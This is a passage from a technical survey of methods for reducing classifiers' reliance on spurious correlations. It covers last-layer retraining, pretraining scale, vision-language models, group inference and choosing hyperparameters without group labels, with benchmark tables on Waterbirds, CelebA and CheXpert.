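A retrained last layer can use only features that the extractor has already learned. The vehicles in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment are one example. Another comes from their work on ImageNet, where networks tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When texture and shape disagreed, the original network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The same limitation probably explains why rebalancing the classifier did not help with rare or unseen attributes in Yang and colleagues' tests.

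Sometimes the network computes a useful feature in an earlier layer but discards it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This method still requires at least one layer to compute the feature.

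The methods also fail if the held-out data contain no minority examples, because the examples with the lowest confidence are then difficult majority examples, and giving them more weight does not discourage the shortcut. Holding out 5% of the Waterbirds training set gives an expected 2.8 waterbirds on land, with about a 6% chance of none. Holding out 20% gives about 11. LaBonte and colleagues found that results on Waterbirds became inconsistent when the retraining set had fewer than ten examples from the worst groups.

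Methods that weight examples by confidence, such as AFR and MARLA, also depend on the network's calibration, or how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose again that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority ones. With $\gamma=4$, each minority example has 37 times the weight of a majority example. If a less confident network makes the same predictions but gives the correct class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is only 2.2. Tuning $\gamma$ can correct for a uniform difference like this, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that MARLA lost little accuracy when they rescaled the network's confidence. But no single value of $\gamma$ can correct for a network that is overconfident on some groups and underconfident on others.

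Examples can also get low confidence for reasons unrelated to their group, such as the wrong labels that cause problems for JTT. On the GRACE heart registry, AFR reached a WGA of only 52.7% when Gourabathina and colleagues tuned it without group labels, compared with 93.3% for ERM.

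## What larger pretrained models change

Last-layer retraining can use only features the network has already learned, so better features might remove much of the problem. Classifiers for Waterbirds usually start from a pretrained network, which has learned general features from a large collection of photographs. In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of collection matters. The table shows their results for ViT-B, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Neither the training set nor the validation set had group labels, so DFR balanced the classes instead of the groups.

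| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.2 million labelled photographs) | 49.4% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million labelled photographs) | 69.9% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags) | 82.7% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 71.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million captioned images) | 26.5% | 77.4% | 42.2% | 70.4% |
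| LAION-2B (2.3 billion captioned images) | 45.2% | 78.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |

Moving from ImageNet-1K to SWAG raised ERM's WGA on Waterbirds by 33 points but DFR's by only 7. Correcting the last layer of the weakest of these three networks worked about as well as pretraining on 3,000 times as many images. Pretraining on more photographs did not help DFR on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. With ResNet-50, an older type of image network, moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K lowered ERM's WGA on CheXpert from 59.2% to 45.3%.

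ERM did worse on Waterbirds in the two CLIP rows than with ImageNet-1K, and the number of images does not explain this. Yang and colleagues also conclude that pretraining with labels mostly beats self-supervised pretraining without them, but their Waterbirds results are less clear. A self-supervised ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-1K reached 63.9% with ERM, compared with 49.4% for the supervised version.

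More pretraining data did not help on text. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and learned from much more text, but it reached 61.0% on CivilComments, compared with 65.6% for BERT. GPT-2 reached 14.7%. All three models date from 2018 or 2019.

### Vision-language models without further training

CLIP and similar vision-language models have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They can classify images without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector.

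Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow, and both may suggest the wrong answer. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the models rank in the same order on two quantities and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

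| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size changed. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but its WGA was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. However, WGA on UrbanCars rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so size seems to have no reliable effect there.

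WGA varies widely even among models with similar overall accuracy. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet had a WGA of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different architectures. Among models of the same type, those trained on larger and curated datasets still tended to do better.

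*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested larger vision-language models that answer questions about images. On images synthesized to contain a misleading attribute, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 51.5% of the time, about 11 points above guessing. Across the models, accuracy was 31 to 50 points lower than on images without such an attribute. Changing the prompts did not help, but fine-tuning on images with many different misleading attributes improved accuracy on attributes absent from the fine-tuning data. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the newest ones.

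### Why a linear classifier can still prefer the shortcut

Training a linear classifier on pretrained features does not remove the bias towards simple features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this bias to differences in variance. On separable data, ordinary training tends towards the max-margin classifier, which keeps its weight vector as short as possible. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$-th principal direction, and $v_k$ the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The squared length of the original weight vector is then

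$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A direction with variance 25 needs only 1/25 the squared weight of a direction with variance 1 to affect the classifier's output equally. The max-margin classifier separates the classes with the smallest weight norm, so it will tend to use the background if the background varies more than the bird in the pretrained features.

Whitening removes this advantage by making the features uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1, without using class or group labels. In one simulation, the shortcut was five times as large as the core feature and matched the label in 90% of the training examples. With these values and more noise dimensions than examples, a theorem by Holstege and colleagues implies that the core feature contributes about 46 times as much as the shortcut to the whitened classifier's output.

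Whitening can also magnify noise, especially when there are about as many noise dimensions as examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before rescaling. They report gains on standard benchmarks for whitening, both alone and combined with DFR. The method depends on the shortcut having a larger variance than the core feature. If the core feature varies more, whitening removes a useful bias toward it.

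### Using language to find the groups

A text encoder offers another substitute for annotations, because it indicates which part of an image vector describes the class. Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, removes that part to make a classifier rely on the shortcut, then uses the classifier's errors to infer groups. CLIP's encoders stay fixed throughout:

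1. Encode a prompt for each class name and make the resulting vectors the rows of a matrix $Z$. Remove the directions they span from every image vector $x$:

$$\tilde x=\Pi x,\qquad \Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z.$$

2. Train a linear classifier on $\tilde x$ to predict the class, correcting for class frequencies. This classifier is deliberately biased.
3. Flag the training images that it misclassifies. The flagged and unflagged images of each class are the inferred groups.
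4. Train a second linear classifier on the full vectors $x$ to predict the inferred group. Use cross-entropy on the adjusted scores

$$h(x)_g+\tau\log\hat\beta_g,$$

where $\hat\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training data and $\tau$ is a setting close to 1.

5. Drop the adjustment and add up the weight vectors of the groups in each class. This gives one weight vector per class, so the final classifier does not have to infer a group for new images.

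A small regression shows why the first step increases bias. Suppose the label, the bird and the background take the values $\pm1$, the bird always matches the label, and the background matches the label in 95% of images. With both features, least squares gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Without the bird, the background's weight rises to $0.95-0.05=0.9$.

The adjustment in step 4 is a form of the logit adjustment described above, applied to groups instead of classes. With the true Waterbirds groups and $\tau=1$, it would favor landbirds on land over waterbirds on land by $\log(3498/56)=4.1$ during training.

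PPA's final classifier is not in general optimal for group-balanced accuracy, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it is. The optimal rule adds the groups' adjusted probabilities, while PPA adds their scores, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the adjusted probabilities are proportional to 0.50 and 0.01 for the two groups of one class, and to 0.20 and 0.20 for those of the other. The optimal rule chooses the first class (0.51 against 0.40), but PPA chooses the second (0.005 against 0.04).

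PPA often did better than Group DRO trained with the true group labels. The table gives WGA for two of CLIP's image encoders, of which ViT-L/14 is the larger. All the trained methods keep the encoder fixed.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2% | 55.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ERM, linear classifier | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
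| JTT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |

PPA had the highest WGA among the methods that trained without group labels, except on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where the contrastive method CFR reached 88.2%. The larger encoder was worse at zero-shot classification on both datasets. Zero-shot scores also depend heavily on the prompts. Mentioning the group in the prompt raised ViT-L/14's WGA on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9%, but slightly lowered it on Waterbirds.

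With ResNet-50, most of the gain on Waterbirds comes from the frequency correction. Without removing the class directions, PPA reached 81.6% on Waterbirds but only 70.0% on CelebA. Replacing the inferred groups with the true ones gave 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA, so better group inference would add at most a few points. On Waterbirds, the inferred minority groups contained 80.4% of the worst group's training images, with a precision of 44.3%, compared with 78.6% and 24.1% for JTT on the same features.

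The classifier in step 4 has 4,096 weights, or 0.016% of the 25.6 million parameters that Zhu and colleagues count for the ResNet-50 model, although their abstract says less than 0.01%. PPA uses no group labels for training, but Zhu and colleagues selected models by WGA on annotated validation data. For BAR, a set of action photographs with no validation set, they instead kept the last checkpoint. With ResNet-50, PPA reached 76.8% on BAR, compared with 54.9% for ERM and 74.4% for zero-shot classification.

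Other methods use language to describe the shortcut itself. According to *SAGE* (2025), RoboShot uses a language model to list likely spurious attributes, while TIE* infers each image's attribute from prompts that describe the shortcut and then removes that attribute's influence from the image vector. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports a gain of roughly 4 to 14 points over the strongest earlier zero-shot method on Waterbirds, depending on the image encoder.

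These methods replace annotations with assumptions about what the model already encodes. RoboShot and TIE* need a shortcut that a person or a language model can describe. PPA does not need such a description, but the text encoder has to represent the class, and the image vectors have to still contain the shortcut after projection. If the text vector for "waterbird" also reflects water, the projection removes some of the shortcut too, which makes the biased classifier less useful. All three methods would miss a scanner artefact that CLIP's encoders do not represent.

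### Combinations missing from the training data

Inferring groups does not help when a group has no training examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues studied this case with sMPI3D, the robotic-arm photographs mentioned above, where the task is to recognize the object's shape. In training, each shape appears in only two to five of the six colours, while the test set contains all combinations equally often. The table gives group-balanced accuracy instead of WGA.

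| Colours per shape in training | Test combinations seen in training | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | Self-supervised start with logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

ERM, Group DRO and JTT score close to the proportion of combinations seen in training, as if they recognized nearly all the familiar combinations and almost none of the new ones. Group DRO did no better even with the true colour labels. With three colours per shape, the self-supervised method scores 80.5%. Perfect accuracy on the seen combinations would contribute only 50 points, so the method must be right on at least 61% of the unseen ones.

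Tsirigotis and colleagues credit this improvement to the pretraining, not the logit adjustment. The biased model inferred the colours poorly here, since adjusting with the true colour labels worked much better. The pretraining used only the same training images, without their labels, so the network had no examples of the missing combinations at that stage either. A different way of learning features can therefore help even without a larger dataset.

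The choice of self-supervised method also affects group-balanced accuracy. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, accuracy was 62.5% with MoCoV2+, 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins, compared with 25.8% for ERM.

### Training on another model's labels

A strong pretrained model may also have to learn from a weaker model's labels, for instance when human labels are scarce. The strong model (the student) often becomes more accurate than the weak one (the teacher), which is called weak-to-strong generalization. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines how minority groups affect this process. The teacher learns from labelled data with a minority share of $\eta_\ell$, then labels a second dataset with a minority share of $\eta_u$. The student trains only on those labels.

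The theory covers linear regression on fixed pretrained features. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. On test data with a minority share of $\eta_t$, their errors are proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } p+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2M,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2M.$$

Here $M$ measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's features, and $p\ge2$ grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent them. The student always has the lower error if $\eta_u=\eta_\ell$, but it can do worse than the teacher if the shares differ. With $\eta_\ell=0.4$, $\eta_u=0.1$ and balanced test data, the teacher's error is $p+0.01M$ and the student's is $1+0.09M$, so the student is worse when $M>12.5(p-1)$.

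The formula also implies that balancing the student's data can backfire. If minority examples make up 5% of the teacher's data, the student's group term is zero when they also make up 5% of the student's data. When they make up 50% of the student's data, the term is $0.2025M$, the same as the teacher's on balanced test data. The teacher's labels are less reliable for the minority, so adding minority examples also adds wrong labels.

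Liu, Dong and Lei tested this prediction on Waterbirds and two similar datasets with ten pairs of pretrained image models, training only the final layers. With a teacher trained on skewed data, raising the minority share in the student's data from its original level (5% or less) to 50% reduced the student's gain in WGA over the teacher in 22 of 30 cases. With a teacher trained on balanced data, raising the minority share from zero increased the gain in 29 of 30 cases.

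Their remedy retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident, using the generalized cross-entropy loss from Learning from Failure. AFR and MARLA instead give more weight to low-confidence examples, which makes sense when the labels are correct. Here, the low-confidence examples are often minority images that the teacher has mislabelled. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the student's WGA by an average of 32% in relative terms when the teacher was skewed and the student data balanced, and by 10% when the teacher was balanced and the student data skewed. The method uses no group labels for training, but any validation images came from the group-balanced test set, which real users would not have.

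## Choosing hyperparameters and stopping points without group labels

On CelebA, Just Train Twice (JTT) reached 81.1% WGA when Liu and colleagues chose its settings by WGA on group-labelled validation data. When Yang and colleagues chose them by worst-class accuracy, JTT's WGA was 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for ERM in the same benchmark. Neither team used group labels in training.

The validation labels explain only part of the gap between the two JTT figures, which come from different experiments. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, training JTT's first network for between 20% and 80% of 30,000 steps. This is at least two epochs on CelebA, so their search left out earlier stopping points. Even when they picked the settings with the highest WGA on the test set, JTT reached only 70.0%. At least 11 points of the gap therefore come from other differences in set-up.

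Comparing results within Yang and colleagues' benchmark is fairer because only the selection score changes. There, JTT reached 66.0% when models were selected by WGA and 48.3% when they were selected by worst-class accuracy. The 66.0% result had a standard deviation of 11.9 points over three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

JTT is the same as ERM when its weight $\lambda$ on errors is 1, so Liu and colleagues concluded that JTT should do at least as well as ERM, given a large enough validation set. This holds only if the search includes values of $\lambda$ near 1 and models are selected by their WGA on the validation set. A model selected by another score can have a lower WGA than ERM, however large the validation set is.

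### Average accuracy

The most common selection score is average validation accuracy. Suppose minority groups make up 5% of the validation set, as they would in a random split of the Waterbirds training data. A one-point loss on the majority then cancels a 19-point gain on the minority. If new settings raise minority accuracy from 30% to 60% but lower majority accuracy from 99% to 97%, the average falls from 95.55% to 95.15%, and an engineer who selects by average accuracy will reject the better model. In CelebA, blond men make up about 0.9% of the images, so even raising accuracy on this group from 0% to 100% would add less than a point to the average.

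The same problem affects the choice of stopping point. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) tracks a network's validation accuracy during training on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the minority groups kept rising while accuracy on the majority groups fell for many epochs before recovering. The paper attributes this to the network learning the shortcut first and then having to unlearn it. Average accuracy dropped during this period, so early stopping based on it would have kept a checkpoint from before the minority groups improved.

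They measure the cost of selecting without group labels with a ratio called the Price of Unawareness. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of settings tried, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}}$ the one with the highest average validation accuracy. The price is

$$\mathrm{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{WGA}_{\mathrm{test}}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}_{\mathrm{test}}(\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}})},$$

which is 1 if average accuracy finds the best settings. JTT's results on Waterbirds, 86.7% with selection by WGA and 62.5% with selection by average accuracy, imply a price of about 1.4. A second measure is the mean WGA over all the settings tried, which is the result to expect from picking one at random, for instance because there is no budget for a search.

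Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared settings for JTT, Learning from Failure and MaskTune on Waterbirds. (MaskTune trains a network a second time with parts of each image masked, so that it has to learn other features.) For each method, the model with the highest validation accuracy had a WGA similar to or below that of an ERM model selected in the same way. They attribute this to selection by average accuracy, which tends to pick settings that make a method behave like ERM if there are any. JTT has many such settings. In Yang and colleagues' search, which draws $\lambda$ from 1 to 316 on a logarithmic scale, about 19% of combinations have a $\lambda$ below 3.

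### Scores based on class labels

Yang and colleagues compared 14 selection scores that need no group labels. They computed each score on validation data throughout each model's training and used it to choose a stopping point. The table shows how many points lower test WGA was at that point than at the same model's best stopping point. The six datasets in the fifth column are CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments, MetaShift and two medical datasets.

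| Selection score | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds | Average, 6 datasets | Average, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

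Worst-class accuracy had the smallest average loss. Its advantage over average accuracy is greatest on CheXpert, where about 90% of the images belong to one class. A network can be about 90% accurate there by always predicting the common class, but its worst-class accuracy would be zero. The accuracy gap between classes is a riskier score, because a network that is equally bad on every class gets a perfect result. On NICO++, which has 60 classes, selecting by this gap lost 27.2 points. Calibration error was the worst of the 14 scores, with an average loss of 17.9 points.

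Selecting by worst-class accuracy loses little here, whereas JTT lost 17.7 points on CelebA. This experiment only chose among checkpoints (saved versions of a network) from a single training run, which share the same objective and settings. Tuning a method means choosing between models that may have learned quite different rules, from something close to ERM to a network trained with 300 times the usual weight on some examples. The table also averages over many algorithms, and some models lost far more than others, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points in the drop on CelebA.

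Worst-class accuracy fails when a small group is hidden inside a large class. Suppose a class has 943 majority examples and 57 minority examples, close to the proportions of women and men among the blond people in CelebA. A network with 95% accuracy on the majority and 45% on the minority has a class accuracy of

$$0.943\times95\%+0.057\times45\%=92.2\%.$$

A second network with 92.6% accuracy on the majority and 85% on the minority has the same class accuracy, although its WGA could be 40 points higher. If the same minority improvement came with a loss of more than 2.4 points on the majority, worst-class accuracy would be higher for the first network.

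In Yang and colleagues' results for JTT on CelebA, worst-class accuracy ranked the models in the opposite order to WGA. The average and class-balanced test accuracies imply that the models selected by worst-class accuracy were right on about 88% of blond people, compared with about 75% for the models selected by WGA. However, the models selected by WGA had a WGA of 66.0%, compared with 48.3% for those selected by worst-class accuracy.

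JTT fell below ERM partly because of the criterion, but also because the 16 random hyperparameter combinations apparently did not include one that matched ERM's accuracy of about 90% on blond people. Such a combination would probably have been selected. The selected JTT models had an average accuracy of 95.9% and a WGA of 48.3%, close to the 95.6% and 47.2% that Tsirigotis and colleagues list for an ERM model chosen without group labels.

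Yang and colleagues report that selecting models by worst-class accuracy instead of WGA lowers WGA by less than two points on average over all methods. The drop is much larger on some datasets, as the next table shows. No method in the table uses group labels for the training set, so DFR balances classes instead of groups.

| Method | CelebA, selected by WGA | CelebA, by worst class | CivilComments, by WGA | CivilComments, by worst class | Waterbirds, by WGA | Waterbirds, by worst class |
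|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| CVaR | 62.2% | 60.2% | 68.7% | 62.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| JTT | 66.0% | 48.3% | 64.3% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Class resampling | 82.2% | 74.1% | 68.2% | 61.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Class reweighting | 81.5% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 59.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| DFR, classes balanced | 86.3% | 73.7% | 66.5% | 64.4% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

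On CelebA, the last four methods lose between 8 and 18 points without validation labels. Waterbirds shows almost no loss because its validation set has balanced backgrounds, so a gain on the minority counts as much as a gain on the majority. On CXRMultisite, several methods scored higher without the labels, which offsets losses elsewhere in the 12-dataset average.

Using group labels for validation does not change ERM's results on any of these datasets, but it does change those of the other methods. On CelebA, JTT beats ERM by 8 points with group-labelled validation data and trails it by 9 points without. A comparison that gives every method these labels will therefore overstate the gain available to users who have none.

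Yang and colleagues note that they considered only one spurious attribute per dataset. When a dataset has several, reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another, and they leave open how well the selection scores work in that case.

### Scores based on inferred groups

Another approach is to estimate the validation groups and compute a metric similar to WGA on them. A biased network can estimate the groups, as in the detection methods above. Tsirigotis and colleagues do this in uLA (bias-unsupervised logit adjustment), also described above. They reuse the linear classifier on self-supervised features that supplies the shortcut values for training. They divide the validation set into cells by true class and this biased classifier's prediction, then choose the hyperparameters and stopping point by accuracy on the cells.

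With $K$ classes, there are $K^2$ cells. Let $S_{y,\hat y}$ contain the validation examples of class $y$ that the biased classifier assigns to class $\hat y$. The validation score of a classifier $f$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{BalAcc}}(f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\hat y}\frac{1}{|S_{y,\hat y}|}\sum_{i\in S_{y,\hat y}}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The score gives every cell equal weight, so a small cell of likely minority examples counts as much as a large cell. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the mean over cells with the minimum, which works better when there are few classes. With ten classes there are 100 cells, some very small, so the minimum would depend heavily on chance.

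This score can distinguish the two networks that worst-class accuracy could not. Suppose the biased classifier misclassifies 5% of the 943 majority examples and 80% of the 57 minority examples. The cell of misclassified examples then contains about 47 from the majority and 46 from the minority. If each network is equally accurate inside and outside the cell, the first gets 70% of the cell right and the second 89%. Although half of this cell belongs to the majority, the estimated groups are accurate enough to identify the better network.

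As in training, the biased classifier must not fit the data too well. If it classified every validation example correctly, the cells that represent minorities would be empty, and only ordinary class accuracy would remain.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the score on the version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the training images contradict the shortcut. They tried many random combinations of settings and compared each run's best validation score with the group-balanced test accuracy of the model it selected. The correlation was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) when the score used the self-supervised classifier and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when it used a network trained on class labels from the start. The intervals overlap slightly. The first score explains about two thirds of the variance in test accuracy, and the second just under half.

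With no group labels for training or selection, uLA reached a WGA of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A similar logit correction by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, tuned with group labels, reached 90.5% and 88.1%. MaskTune, which does not use a validation score for selection, reached 86.4% and 78.0%. These results do not show how much uLA's validation score helped, because uLA also changes the pretraining and the training loss. On Waterbirds, uLA also took its features from a network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet rather than from self-supervised learning on the task's own images.

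The procedure is still circular in one respect, because Tsirigotis and colleagues also tune how long to train the biased classifier, and changing that classifier changes the cells. Scores from different biased classifiers therefore measure different quantities, and a choice that makes the cells easier could raise the score without improving the final network.

Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang proposed a related approach in 2021, using networks stopped early in training to estimate the validation groups. This method has a WGA of 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA in Tsirigotis and colleagues' comparison. It also requires choosing a suitable stopping point for the first network without group labels. uLA is less sensitive to the stopping point because its features are fixed, although Tsirigotis and colleagues still tune the number of steps.

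XRM counts flipped labels to score the inferred groups before training the final network. This avoids training a second network for every grouping, but the count is useful only if more flips mean better groups. All these scores assume, as group inference itself does, that the biased network relies on the feature the user wants to avoid.

### A method with no settings of its own

If choosing settings is so difficult, a method with fewer of them has an advantage even if its best possible result is lower. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB) to add no hyperparameters to ordinary training:

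1. Train a network as usual, and record the loss of every training example after each epoch.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into two clusters according to their full loss histories. Treat the smaller cluster as the minority.
3. Repeat examples from the smaller cluster until both clusters are the same size.
4. Train the same kind of network from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Using each example's loss history removes the need to choose a stopping epoch, as JTT requires. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the share of minority examples that a single checkpoint identifies falls quickly as training continues, at a different rate on each dataset. But if the network learned an example late, its loss history still shows high early losses, even if its final loss is zero. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller loss-history clusters contained a much higher proportion of minority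 examples than the training set as a whole.

TAB balances the clusters instead of using JTT's weight $\lambda$. Suppose that, in the class of 1,000 examples above, the smaller cluster contains 45 of the 57 minority examples and 55 majority examples. The other cluster has 900 examples, so TAB includes each example in the smaller cluster nine times. Minority examples then make up about 23% of the class, up from 5.7%. If a class splits into two clusters of similar size, the weights hardly change.

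This automatic weighting can also do harm. If the smaller cluster consists of 30 mislabelled examples in a class of 1,000, TAB repeats each of them about 32 times. A JTT user could in principle lower $\lambda$, but TAB has no setting to adjust. Two clusters may also be too few for a class with several minorities.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that TAB had a higher WGA than earlier methods that don't use group labels, and kept overall accuracy about the same. TAB does not remove the selection problem entirely, since users must still choose the underlying network's learning rate, weight penalty and number of epochs. Sagawa and colleagues showed that the last two can matter a great deal.

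### Too few minority examples to compare models

Even perfect group labels do not help much if the validation set contains very few minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) tested correction methods for image classifiers under these conditions, using small training and validation sets in which the shortcut was extremely strong. According to the study, earlier evaluations made tuning look easier than it is because their validation sets contained plenty of minority examples.

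The study compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. It ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds copies of training images altered to change the network's prediction, was the most consistent method. Model selection and tuning were unreliable because minority examples were scarce. According to the study, this is a significant obstacle to using such methods in safety-critical areas.

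The Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, contains 133 waterbirds on land. A validation set of the same size with the training set's proportions would contain about 14. For a network with 80% accuracy on this group, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is 3.5 points with 133 images and 10.7 points with 14.

Suppose one network is right on 85% of waterbirds on land and another is right on 70%. If their errors are independent, the worse network will match or beat the better one about 23% of the time on 14 images, but only about 0.2% of the time on 133. Searching over many settings makes choosing a worse network more likely, because more of them get a chance to score well by luck. Accuracy estimates for inferred groups have the same sampling error, plus error from examples put in the wrong group.

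Collecting more unlabelled data does not solve this efficiently. A validation set with the training set's proportions would need about 11,400 images, nearly ten times as many as the standard set, to include 133 waterbirds on land. Using a biased network to find likely minority examples and annotating only those would take less work, but the resulting sample would over-represent the examples that this network gets wrong.

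### Selecting a model or retraining it

Using group-labeled validation examples only to choose settings may be wasteful. Choosing among 16 combinations of settings uses at most four bits of information from the labels ($\log_2 16=4$), however many examples there are. Retraining the last layer with DFR uses the same labels to set thousands of weights.

Yang and colleagues tested DFR in three ways that help separate the two uses. For the last column of the table, they balanced the groups but also selected the settings on the test set, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

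| Dataset | Classes balanced, selected by worst class | Classes balanced, selected by WGA | Groups balanced, selected on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| CivilComments | 64.4% | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds | 89.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| MultiNLI | 63.8% | 63.8% | 68.5% |

On CelebA, selection alone adds 12.6 points, and balancing the groups adds at most 4.1 more. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, selection by worst-group accuracy adds nothing, and only the group-balanced version improves. The case for retraining is therefore stronger on datasets where worst-class accuracy already selects good settings.

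Experiments by Qiu and colleagues showed that when only a handful of group labels are available, using them for selection is safer than retraining on them. Retraining becomes practical with dozens of labelled examples per group, but some of those examples must still be held out to choose the strength of DFR's penalty.

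## Testing methods under no, partial and full knowledge of the groups

Most published comparisons select models by their WGA on the same groups used for testing, but a hospital or company deploying a classifier may know only some of those groups, or none. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore evaluated MARLA, their low-rank correction of the last layer, and its competitors in three settings that differ in which group labels are available for choosing hyperparameters and stopping points.

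| Setting | Validation group labels | Score that selects the model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | None | Worst-class accuracy | WGA over all test groups |
| Partial knowledge | One attribute | WGA over the groups which that attribute defines | WGA over all test groups, including unknown ones |
| Full knowledge | All tested groups | WGA over all groups | WGA over all test groups |

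In the partial setting, methods that need group labels for training, such as Group DRO, are trained with labels for the known attribute only. The no-knowledge and full-knowledge settings use the same training runs and differ only in the score used to select the final model.

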